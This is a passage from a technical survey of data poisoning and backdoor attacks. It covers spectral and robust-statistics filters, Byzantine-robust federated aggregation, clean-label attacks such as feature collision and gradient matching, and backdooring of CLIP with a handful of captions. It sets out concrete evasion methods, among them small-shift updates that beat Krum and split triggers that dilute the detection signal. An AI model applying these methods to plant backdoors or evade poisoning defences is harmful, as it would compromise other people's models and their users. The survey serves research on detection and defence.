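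Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small marks, such as a single coloured pixel. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean images with the target label. In the eight attacks in their main results, the backdoor worked on 74 to 99.8% of marked images with 250 poisoned images, and on 90 to 99.9% with 500. One round of filtering left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the rate at which marked images received the attacker's label differed by less than one percentage point from the rate in a network trained without poison. Accuracy on clean images remained at 92 to 93%.

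At the lower budget, the filter left less poison when the network had learned the backdoor better. Four attacks had success rates above 97%, and the filter removed all of their poison. The other four had success rates of 74%, 83%, 89% and 90%, and the filter left 57, 24, 10 and 7 poisoned images respectively. This fits the reasoning behind the filter, since a mark stands out in the representation only if the network relies on it.

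### Why the signal fades at small budgets

Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with one label, and let Δ be the difference between the average representations of the poisoned and clean images. The overall average then lies εΔ from the clean average and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. The covariance matrix records how much the representations vary in every direction. The gap between the two groups adds the following to it:

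(1 − ε)·ε²·ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1 − ε)²·ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The matrix ΔΔᵀ has variance only along Δ, so the poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in that direction and nothing in perpendicular directions. When ε is small, the added variance is almost proportional to ε, so an attacker who cuts the budget to a tenth also cuts the filter's signal to about a tenth, even if each poisoned image stands out as much as before.

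Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate the two groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. That result ignores sampling error. For a finite dataset of sufficient size, they proved a version with 10 in place of 6. In units of σ, the required shifts are:

| Poisoned share of the label | Shift, ignoring sampling error | Shift, finite dataset |
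|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 24 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 100 |

The filter may work with smaller shifts, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to ensure that very few clean images lie as far out as the poison. The inequality holds for any distribution, so its bound is conservative. It guarantees that at most 0.1% of clean images lie more than 32 standard deviations from the mean, whereas 3.3 standard deviations would be enough if the data were normally distributed.

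However, the filter works only if it scores the images along the right direction. Suppose that the clean images with one label have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and that the poisoned images have the same spread but are centered 40 units away along B. If ε is 10%, the variance along B rises from 1 to 145. That exceeds the 100 along A, so the filter scores the images along B and catches the poisoned ones. If ε is 1%, the variance along B rises only to about 17, so the filter scores the images along A. The poisoned images look like the clean ones in that direction, even though they lie 40 standard deviations away along B.

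### Measuring against the clean images

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this failure on CIFAR-10. They marked pictures of trucks with one pixel, labelled them as deer, and compared the spectral filter with their own, SPECTRE:

| Poisoned images | As a share of clean deer images | Attack success without a filter | Removed by the spectral filter | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
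| 500 | 10% | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 5% | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 2.5% | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 8% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral filter removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. The backdoor didn't stop working until the number of poisoned images fell to around 30, so the filter missed all the poison across much of the range where the attack worked.

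SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example above, this divides distances along A by 10, so the variance along A falls to 1. The variance along B stays at about 17 and is now the largest.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the images would also set the variance along B to 1, removing the signal the filter needs. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean mean and covariance with methods from robust statistics, which tolerate a share of arbitrary records. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, describe the basic procedure for a mean, which finds the direction of greatest variance, discards the records that lie unusually far out along it, and repeats until no direction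 has more variance than clean data should. A related procedure estimates the covariance. Hayase and colleagues' filter removed none of the 125 poisoned images without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust one.

The theory behind the robust estimate assumes bell-shaped data and on the order of d²/ε² records, where d is the number of dimensions. These experiments had far too few records, with only about 5,000 images per label and 4,096 dimensions per representation. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduced the representations to far fewer dimensions. No single number of dimensions suited every attack, so they tried a range and kept the one that gave the strongest sign of outliers.

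An attacker can also weaken the signal by making the poisoned images less alike. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that divides the poisoned images into three groups, each with its own marked pixel, and uses all three pixels at once on the images the attacker wants misclassified. If the three marks shift the representation in unrelated directions, each direction gets only about a third of the extra variance. With 500 poisoned images and no filter, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The spectral filter removed 147 of the poisoned images, compared with 471 when they all had the same mark. SPECTRE removed 486. It scores images with a method from Dong, Hopkins and Li that takes into account every direction with unusually high variance, giving more weight to those with the most.

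SPECTRE sometimes failed to stop the attack with three marks and 125 poisoned images. In tests with nine other pairs of labels, it removed at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs. For one of these three, where the attacker labelled dogs as cats, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after filtering and retraining, compared with 53% without a filter. Hayase and colleagues suspected that the network had merged the representations of poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined.

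Some attacks evade these filters. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) made poisoned images with no visible trigger and with representations that hardly differ from those of clean images with the target label. They told the spectral filter which label to check and had it flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of labels, it flagged no poisoned images, while 135 images chosen at random would have included more than a dozen. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports tests of SPECTRE on small synthetic datasets that an attacker had condensed from larger ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images well on one collection, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another.

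*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the spectral filter for networks trained on program code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. If the poison also made up 1% of the examples with the target label, the condition from Tran and colleagues would require a shift of at least 24 standard deviations.

### Filtering by gradient

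*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied the same kind of test to gradients. A small share of poisoned records can have much effect only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions, which creates high variance along one direction. Sever trains a model, calculates each record's gradient at the final parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes the records furthest out along that direction and trains again, usually for several rounds.

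Filtering by variance also limits the damage from poison that escapes the filter. To shift the average gradient by an amount s, a poisoned share ε must lie about s/ε from the clean average, which adds roughly s²/ε to the variance. If filtering continues until no direction has much more variance than the clean level σ², then s cannot be much larger than σ√ε. That limit is about 0.1σ for 1% poison and 0.03σ for 0.1%. A smaller share of poison is harder to find, but it also shifts the average less.

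Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a guarantee of this form for the whole training procedure. If the clean gradients are well behaved, the average clean gradient at the final parameters is at most on the order of σ√ε, plus a term for imperfect training. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters. By contrast, they noted that simple outlier removal tolerates a poisoned share of only about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

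The test of Sever on the Enron emails used attacks that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had designed to get past older filters. The classifier's error was 3% without poison. With 1% poison, or about 41 emails, the worst attack raised the error to 7.3% despite Sever, while the worst results for the other filters ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, Sever's worst result was 13.5%.

Six of the 48 attacks at 3% accounted for the high errors. At first the classifier sorted some of the poisoned emails correctly by a safe margin, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. Once Sever had removed other poisoned emails, the retrained classifier got these wrong and their gradients became large. Two rounds of filtering did not remove them all, but a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

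Sever's guarantee does not cover backdoors. It concerns the loss on clean data, and a backdoor like the odd word's weight in the ridge regression example does not change that loss. Tran and colleagues tried this family of methods on their poisoned images and could not reliably detect the poison. This is probably because a network fits the poisoned images almost perfectly by the end of training, which leaves their gradients close to zero.

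## A minority of participants in distributed training

Filters for email and images need access to the training records. In federated learning, those records stay on their owners' devices. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and Apple does the same for speech recognition in Siri. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
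2. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data.
3. The participant sends back an update, which lists its changes to the parameters.
4. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, usually a plain average, and changes the model accordingly.

Distributed training in a data centre is similar, but one organisation usually owns all the machines and divides the data among them. In both settings, researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack. The attacker's budget here is the number of hostile participants rather than the number of records.

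*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to use such a participant. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the participant's records, and the normal software computes the update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly. Model poisoning is harder but more powerful, because the attacker can send updates that no data would produce.

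### One participant can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one hostile participant who knows the other updates can set a weighted average of all the updates to any value. Suppose 49 honest participants send updates that would raise a parameter by 1 on average. A 50th participant who wants to lower it by 1 sends −99, and the average becomes (49 − 99)/50 = −1. The attacker can do this for every parameter at once. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can still ruin the model by sending an enormous update.

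The server could instead choose the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two hostile participants can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme update, which moves the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends that average. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server chooses it.

The Krum rule ignores updates that are far from the others. With n participants, of whom at most f are hostile, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server then applies the update with the smallest total and discards the rest.

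The proof that Krum works requires n, the number of participants, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number of hostile ones. It also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the random error in one participant's estimate, about 24 times as long when 12 of 50 participants are hostile. Participants can reduce their errors by using larger batches, but gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails.

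Multi-Krum averages several well-scoring updates, where Krum uses only one, and often performs better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and improved the known error bounds for Krum.

### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that participants sent for that parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

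The median and the trimmed mean both limit the damage. Suppose 45 honest participants send values for one parameter that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and five hostile ones each send a million. The median moves only to about the 55th percentile of the honest values, or 0.14σ above their centre. A trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values removes all the hostile ones, but it also removes the five lowest honest values, so the result is about 0.21σ too high.

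For strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction, Yin and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

ε/√k + 1/√(kn)

where n is the number of participants, k is the number of records each one holds, and ε is the hostile share. (The expression leaves out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters.) The trimmed mean achieves this order of error under mild conditions, and so does the median if each participant has at least about as many records as there are participants. Adding participants reduces only the second term. If the hostile share stays the same, their effect remains.

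These results assume that the gradients for each parameter are not too skewed or heavy-tailed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that without this assumption, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

### Small shifts that look honest

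In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) observed that the existing defences relied on hostile updates lying far from honest ones. Honest updates differ because each participant trains on different records, so hostile participants can all send the same update, shifted slightly from the average in every parameter, and remain within the normal spread. They don't need to see anyone else's data, since they can estimate the average and spread from updates computed on their own clean data.

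The permitted shift depends on how many honest participants the attacker needs on the far side of the hostile value to make it the median. For n participants, m of them hostile, that number is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker then looks up the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Every hostile participant sends μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that parameter.

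With 24 hostile participants out of 50, s = 26 − 24 = 2. The attacker needs Φ(z) to be just under 48/50, or 0.96, so z is 1.75. If two honest values are higher than the hostile ones, the hostile values rank third to 26th from the top and include both middle values, so the median is 1.75σ too high.

However, this formula counts all 50 participants as possible sources of the two higher values, which can come only from the 26 honest ones. On average, only about one of those 26 would exceed 1.75σ. Replacing 48/50 with 24/26 gives a safer shift of 1.43σ.

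Baruch and colleagues tested larger shifts than their formula permits. In their MNIST test, 12 of 51 participants were hostile. The formula gives a limit of about 0.6σ for that case, but they used 1.5σ, and the attack still reduced accuracy under every rule. The limit is a condition for capturing the median, and an attack can do harm without capturing it.

On CIFAR-10, they made 20% of participants hostile and used a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, their small network classified 59.6% of test images correctly. They reported accuracy drops of up to 66%, which must be relative to that figure, and the table converts them to accuracies. The last two columns come from a separate backdoor attack with 12 hostile participants out of 51 and a limit of 0.2σ on the shift. Bulyan, one of the rules tested, uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes their trimmed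 mean.

| Aggregation rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the hostile updates. If a fifth of the participants shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. Krum applies a single update, so if it selects a hostile one, the model receives the full shift. Bulyan first discards many updates, and hostile ones can make up nearly half of those that remain. Plain averaging is still vulnerable, however. Baruch and colleagues note that the attacker could have one participant send a huge update in case the server uses averaging. In another MNIST test with a larger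 shift, the backdoor worked on every marked image under plain averaging.

Krum fails because it judges updates by their distance from one another. Suppose honest updates vary independently in every parameter, with variance σ², and hostile updates are identical, each shifted by σ from the honest average. The squared distance between two honest updates then averages 2σ² per parameter, as does the distance between a hostile update and an honest one. The distance between two hostile updates is zero. With 10 hostile participants out of 50, Krum adds up each update's 38 smallest distances and selects the update with the lowest total. In units of σ² per parameter, an honest update scores about 38 × 2 = 76. A hostile update has nine identical neighbours, so it scores about 29 × 2 = 58 and is selected. As with the nearest-neighbour filters for spam, records that agree with one another look more normal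 than honest ones.

Most of the tests used hostile shares of 20% or 24%, far more than the budgets in most other poisoning research. When Baruch and colleagues lowered the share on CIFAR-10, they found that 10% could still cause major damage under the robust rules. With 5%, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. A hostile update with a shift below σ is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum may choose it even if only one participant sends it.

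### The same shift in every round

A shift too small to notice in one round can still accumulate. The five hostile participants out of 50 move the median by 0.14σ per round, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the median of the 45 honest values varies by about 0.19σ from round to round. Over 100 rounds, the random errors partly cancel and typically add up to 1.9σ, while the hostile shifts add up to 14σ. In practice, as the model moves away from its best parameters, the honest gradients start to point back toward them, which limits the drift.

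Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule which judges each round alone can prevent this. Such a rule gives the same result if the participants exchange names after every round, so it cannot detect that the same few always push in the same direction. For any such rule, there are problems on which the final loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

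εσ²/μ

where σ² is now the variance of an honest participant's gradient and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. More rounds do not remove this error. It is larger when the loss is flatter, because the honest gradients then push back less. In the ridge regression example, the odd word's weight was an extreme case, since the clean records did not push on it at all.

To use information from earlier rounds, Karimireddy and colleagues have each participant send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

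new average = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old average

With β = 0.9, the influence of each gradient fades over roughly ten rounds. Independent errors shrink to about 0.23 of their original size, while a constant shift keeps its full size. A shift of one original standard deviation therefore equals more than four of the new, smaller ones, or about 14 with β = 0.99. The attacker can shrink the shift to fit the narrower spread, but a smaller shift does less damage.

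The server combines these averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, v, and measures the distance from v to each participant's average. If the distance is greater than a limit τ, the server shortens the difference to τ. It then adds the mean of the differences to v. One participant among n can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. Clipping needs much less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

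Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitably robust rule eventually drives the average squared gradient to zero, so hostile participants can slow training but not stop it. For centred clipping, their proof covers hostile shares up to 10%. In experiments with higher shares, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, of whom 5 were hostile in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping had the best results in almost all tests. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it performed nearly as well as training without an attack.

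The proof assumes that the hostile participants stay the same throughout training and that all participants' data come from the same distribution. If the hostile participants could change from round to round, the earlier impossibility result would apply to every method. Momentum also requires a history for each participant, which is hard to build when a server picks a few phones from millions in each round and may rarely pick the same one twice.

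Robust rules can also discard useful information from honest participants. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models, with no attackers, on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Krum and the median-based rules treated gradients from the rarer classes as outliers, so the models learned only the two most common classes and accuracy stopped at 75%, those classes' share of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean avoided this failure.

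### How many participants an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that research on these attacks assumed unrealistic budgets. Gboard, for example, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices. The researchers put the practical limit at around 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These estimates come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measured attacks, and they assume that the operator blocks fake accounts.

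Even these shares amount to many devices. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a price of about $25 per phone, so buying them would cost $2.5 million before paying anyone to run the attack. They argue that someone who controlled so many phones could make money more easily from fraud.

They tested attacks that aimed to reduce general accuracy, using 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants and selecting 25 to 50 in each round. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records. With plain averaging, they reported these accuracies:

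| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives a baseline of 82.3% and drops of about 5 percentage points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

Simple defences worked well at these budgets. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a limit, each kept the loss of accuracy to at most one percentage point. To test whether damage built up slowly, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran model poisoning for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants hostile. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean remained effective, while accuracy with norm bounding fell by less than 5 percentage points. They also found that limiting how much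 data each participant could contribute protected effectively against data poisoning.

Sampling explains much of the plain average's apparent resilience. If 0.01% of participants are hostile and the server selects 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile participant. But Shejwalkar and colleagues state that a production system may select up to 5,000, and then about 39% of rounds would include at least one. They acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective against the plain average. They also report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which favours the plain average because a model that trains well before a hostile update ruins it still gets a good score.

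They found data poisoning completely ineffective in training among up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, even when the server simply averaged the participants' updates. They considered model poisoning impractical there, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and remain undetected. These results are evidence against the claim that a small minority can easily ruin a production model, but none of them covers backdoors.

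### Learning from untrusted batches

Whole participants can be easier to judge than individual records. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, considered a server that estimates how often people type each word in a given context. Each person supplies k records, which together form a "batch", and a share ε of the people are hostile.

Suppose honest people choose between two words with equal probability, and 10% of people are hostile. If the server pools all the records without tracking who sent them, the hostile people can always choose the first word and raise its overall share from 50% to 55%. If the server instead keeps each person's records in a separate batch of 100, the first word's share in an honest batch has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A batch with a share of 100% is ten standard deviations above the expected 50% and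 easy to reject. To stay within two standard deviations, hostile people can choose the first word at most 60% of the time, which raises its overall share to only 51%. With 10,000 records per batch, the same two-standard-deviation limit keeps the overall share to 50.1%.

The damage therefore falls with the square root of the batch size. Qiao and Valiant proved that the server can estimate the word probabilities with an error on the order of

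η + ε/√k

where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. The term η is a limit on how far any honest person's own probabilities differ from the target, measured in the same way. No method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited batches. Without information about batches, an error of at least ε can be unavoidable. If honest people all have the same probabilities, the bound has the same ε/√k term as the one for distributed training, because in both cases the attacker can hide only within the random variation of k honest records.

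When the vocabulary is large, even honest batches differ greatly from one another. If all 10,000 words in a vocabulary are equally likely, a batch of 100 records contains at most 1% of them, so the distance between its word shares and the true probabilities is at least 1.98 out of a maximum of 2. But the total share of any fixed set of words, such as those that begin with "s", varies by only about 1/√k between honest batches. Qiao and Valiant therefore compared the batches on every possible set of words. The number of sets doubles with each additional word, so their algorithm is too slow for a real vocabulary. Its guarantee also requires ε to be below 1/900.

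Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a much faster algorithm whose proof allows ε up to 0.4. For a set of words, it finds the median share across all batches. Each batch scores zero if its share is close to the median, and otherwise scores the squared distance. If the total score for a set is too high, the algorithm deletes batches at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to go, until the total is acceptable. Jain and Orlitsky proved that each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being hostile. With enough batches, and if honest people share the same probabilities, the final error is at most

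100ε√(log(1/ε)/k)

This guarantee is loose for small batches. When 1% of batches are hostile, the bound is below ε only if each batch contains more than about 46,000 records. However, in simulations with up to 49% hostile batches, the algorithm did nearly as well as one given a list of the hostile batches.

Both results require most batches to contain no poisoned records. An attacker who controls 1% of all records gains little by concentrating them in 1% of the batches, where they have to resemble honest data as a group. But if the attacker can put one poisoned record into each batch of 100, no batch is clean and the guarantees no longer apply.

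## A few images among millions

Most of the attacks on distributed training aimed to lower a model's general accuracy. An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one particular image can change much less, and may not need to choose any labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who slightly alters an ordinary picture, posts it online and waits for someone to collect it as training data. The picture still gets the correct label, so checking the labels finds no errors. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and it needs no trigger because the network misclassifies the unaltered target image.

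### A frog with an aeroplane's representation

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of an aeroplane, the target t, as a frog. The attacker starts from a picture of a frog, the base b, and searches for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the image's representation just before the network's final layer. The first term pulls that representation towards the aeroplane's. The second keeps the pixels close to the frog's, and β sets how strictly. A person who looks at the result sees a frog, but its representation nearly coincides with the aeroplane's. When the network trains on this image with the label "frog", the boundary between the two classes has to shift to put it on the frog side, and the aeroplane next to it may end up there too. This method is known as feature collision.

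One poisoned image can be enough if the defender reuses an existing network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues added a single poisoned image to 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test photographs, and it succeeded every time. Overall test accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. However, the setting favoured the attacker, who knew the reused network. The last layer also had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

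The same attack fails when all the layers are trained, because the earlier layers adjust until the poisoned frog's representation rejoins those of the other frogs, while the aeroplane's stays among the aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this on CIFAR-10 by making about 50 poisoned images, 0.1% of the training set, from different base pictures and blending a faint copy of the target into each one. The network would then have to find features that separate the target from all 50. The base pictures had to vary so that the poisoned images had in common only what they shared with the target. The attack worked about 60% of the time when it tried to pass off birds as dogs.

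If a poisoned image is labelled as a frog but the model represents it similarly to images of aeroplanes, its nearest neighbours will have a different label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this mismatch to detect poisoned images, comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the model's representation space.

### Imitating the gradient of a wrong label

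*Witches' Brew* introduced an attack that does not depend on such collisions and works on networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the target itself with the wrong label, its gradient would push the network in exactly the right direction. A clean-label attacker cannot do that, but can alter many correctly labelled images so that their gradients add up to a push in the same direction. The attacker minimises

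1 − cos(g, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

where g is the gradient of the target with the wrong label and p₁ to pₖ are the gradients of the k poisoned images. The cosine is 1 if g and the sum point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Only the direction counts, because the lengths of gradients vary greatly during training.

The attacker computes these gradients on one trained network, but the defender's network starts from different random values, so the match can't be exact. In the experiments, the gradients of the defender's batches still pointed slightly in the attacker's direction, on average, throughout training. Without poison, they came to point slightly away from it.

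On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) succeeded in 90% of attempts on ResNet-18, a standard image network. The feature collision attack succeeded in 1% of attempts under the same conditions. The poisoned images did not cluster around the target in the network's representation, so checking the target's neighbours would reveal little. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, altering 0.05% of them succeeded for eight of ten targets, with one network trained per target.

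The poisoned share of the affected class is much larger than these percentages, because every poisoned image came from the class to which the attacker wanted to assign the target. In CIFAR-10, 500 images are a tenth of a class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% of its images means altering about half of an average class. An attacker would struggle to do that just by posting pictures, although not every poisoned image has to reach the defender. When the defender discarded a random half of the ImageNet training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% discarded, it succeeded in three of five.

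Poisoning also works better when all the poisoned images aim at a single target. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 4% for four targets gave each as many poisoned images as the single target had, but the success rate rose only to 65%. Unrelated targets need gradients in different directions, so images poisoned for one target do little for the others and may partly cancel the poison meant for them.

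The experiments also included training with clipped and noisy gradients, a technique from differential privacy that limits the influence of individual records. Adding enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points.

### The same attacks under the same conditions

Researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, with different budgets and different limits on how much a poisoned image could change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings. They ran 100 trials of each and obtained success rates of 69 to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time.

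Feature collision proved fragile. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the defender used random crops and flips of the training images, which is standard practice. It fell below 20% when the defender's network had a different design from the attacker's, and to 7% when the target photograph appeared as its mirror image. An attack on a physical object would face much larger changes than that, since a car never looks quite the same in two photographs. Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also visibly distorted. (An attacker can prepare for routine crops and flips. In *Witches' Brew*, they cut the success rate from 100% to 33%, but it recovered to 91% when the attacker simulated them while making the poison.)

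Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested attacks under common rules. In one test, the defender retrained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In another, the defender trained from scratch on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. A third test used the 100,000 images of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 250 of them poisoned. No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. The table shows the success rates of three attacks. Bullseye Polytope, a relative of feature collision, surrounds the target with several poisoned images.

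| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The CIFAR-10 results for models trained from scratch are averages over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew. *Witches' Brew* reports that in one run of the same test, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on the known design and 8% on the least similar one. When the attacker used all three designs to make the poison, the average success rate rose from 30% to 41%.

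Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied dataset size while holding the poisoning rate at 1%. Success rates changed considerably but showed no consistent trend across the attacks. They concluded that a percentage alone does not describe an attacker's budget, and that comparisons between attacks on datasets of different sizes are unreliable.

### Three captions in three million

Clean-label attackers keep their labels correct because they expect someone to check them. When models learn from captioned images on the web, usually no one checks the captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models of this kind, using an open-source version of OpenAI's CLIP.

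CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training makes each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. In a batch of n pairs, let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j. The usual loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/T) / (exp(s(i, 1)/T) + … + exp(s(i, n)/T)) ]

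where T is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss separates matching from mismatched pairs. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs, so training pulled each image towards one caption and away from 1,023 others.

To classify a photograph, the user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. An attacker who wants a certain photograph classified as a basketball can therefore add it to the training data with captions that mention basketballs. The attacker can supply the wrong label directly, so they don't need to imitate its gradient.

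A single false pair might not have the intended effect. The model can fit it by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the photograph's. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the photograph with several different captions, all naming the same wrong class. Moving one photograph's embedding is simpler than moving every caption's. The clean data probably help the attacker too. Many clean pairs contain the word "basketball", and training on them keeps its meaning stable. The target photograph occurs in no clean pair, so clean data affect its embedding only indirectly, through images that resemble it.

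The main experiment used Conceptual Captions, a set of three million image-caption pairs from the web. When three of the pairs were poisoned (0.0001% of the data), the model assigned the target image to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. Training made 30 passes through the data, so at most 90 of roughly 88,000 training steps included a poisoned pair.

On a second collection with 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time. That is half as often as three pairs did on the first collection, even though the fraction of poisoned data was the same. The two collections differ in more than size, so the result doesn't show how the number of pairs needed grows with the dataset, but it does suggest that three would not be enough everywhere.

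### A backdoor at one image in ten thousand

Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor, using a small square pattern as the trigger. They added it to many different images and gave them captions naming the attacker's class. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, or 0.01%, the backdoor worked 50% of the time. The backdoor needed a hundred times as many pairs as the attack on a single photograph because it had to work on images the model had never seen.

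They then tested whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the training data mattered. Training enough models to measure success rates precisely would have taken too much computation, so they measured how similar the embeddings of two unrelated images became when both carried the trigger. The similarity averaged about 0.1 for ordinary images and 0.78 with the backdoor, about five standard deviations higher.

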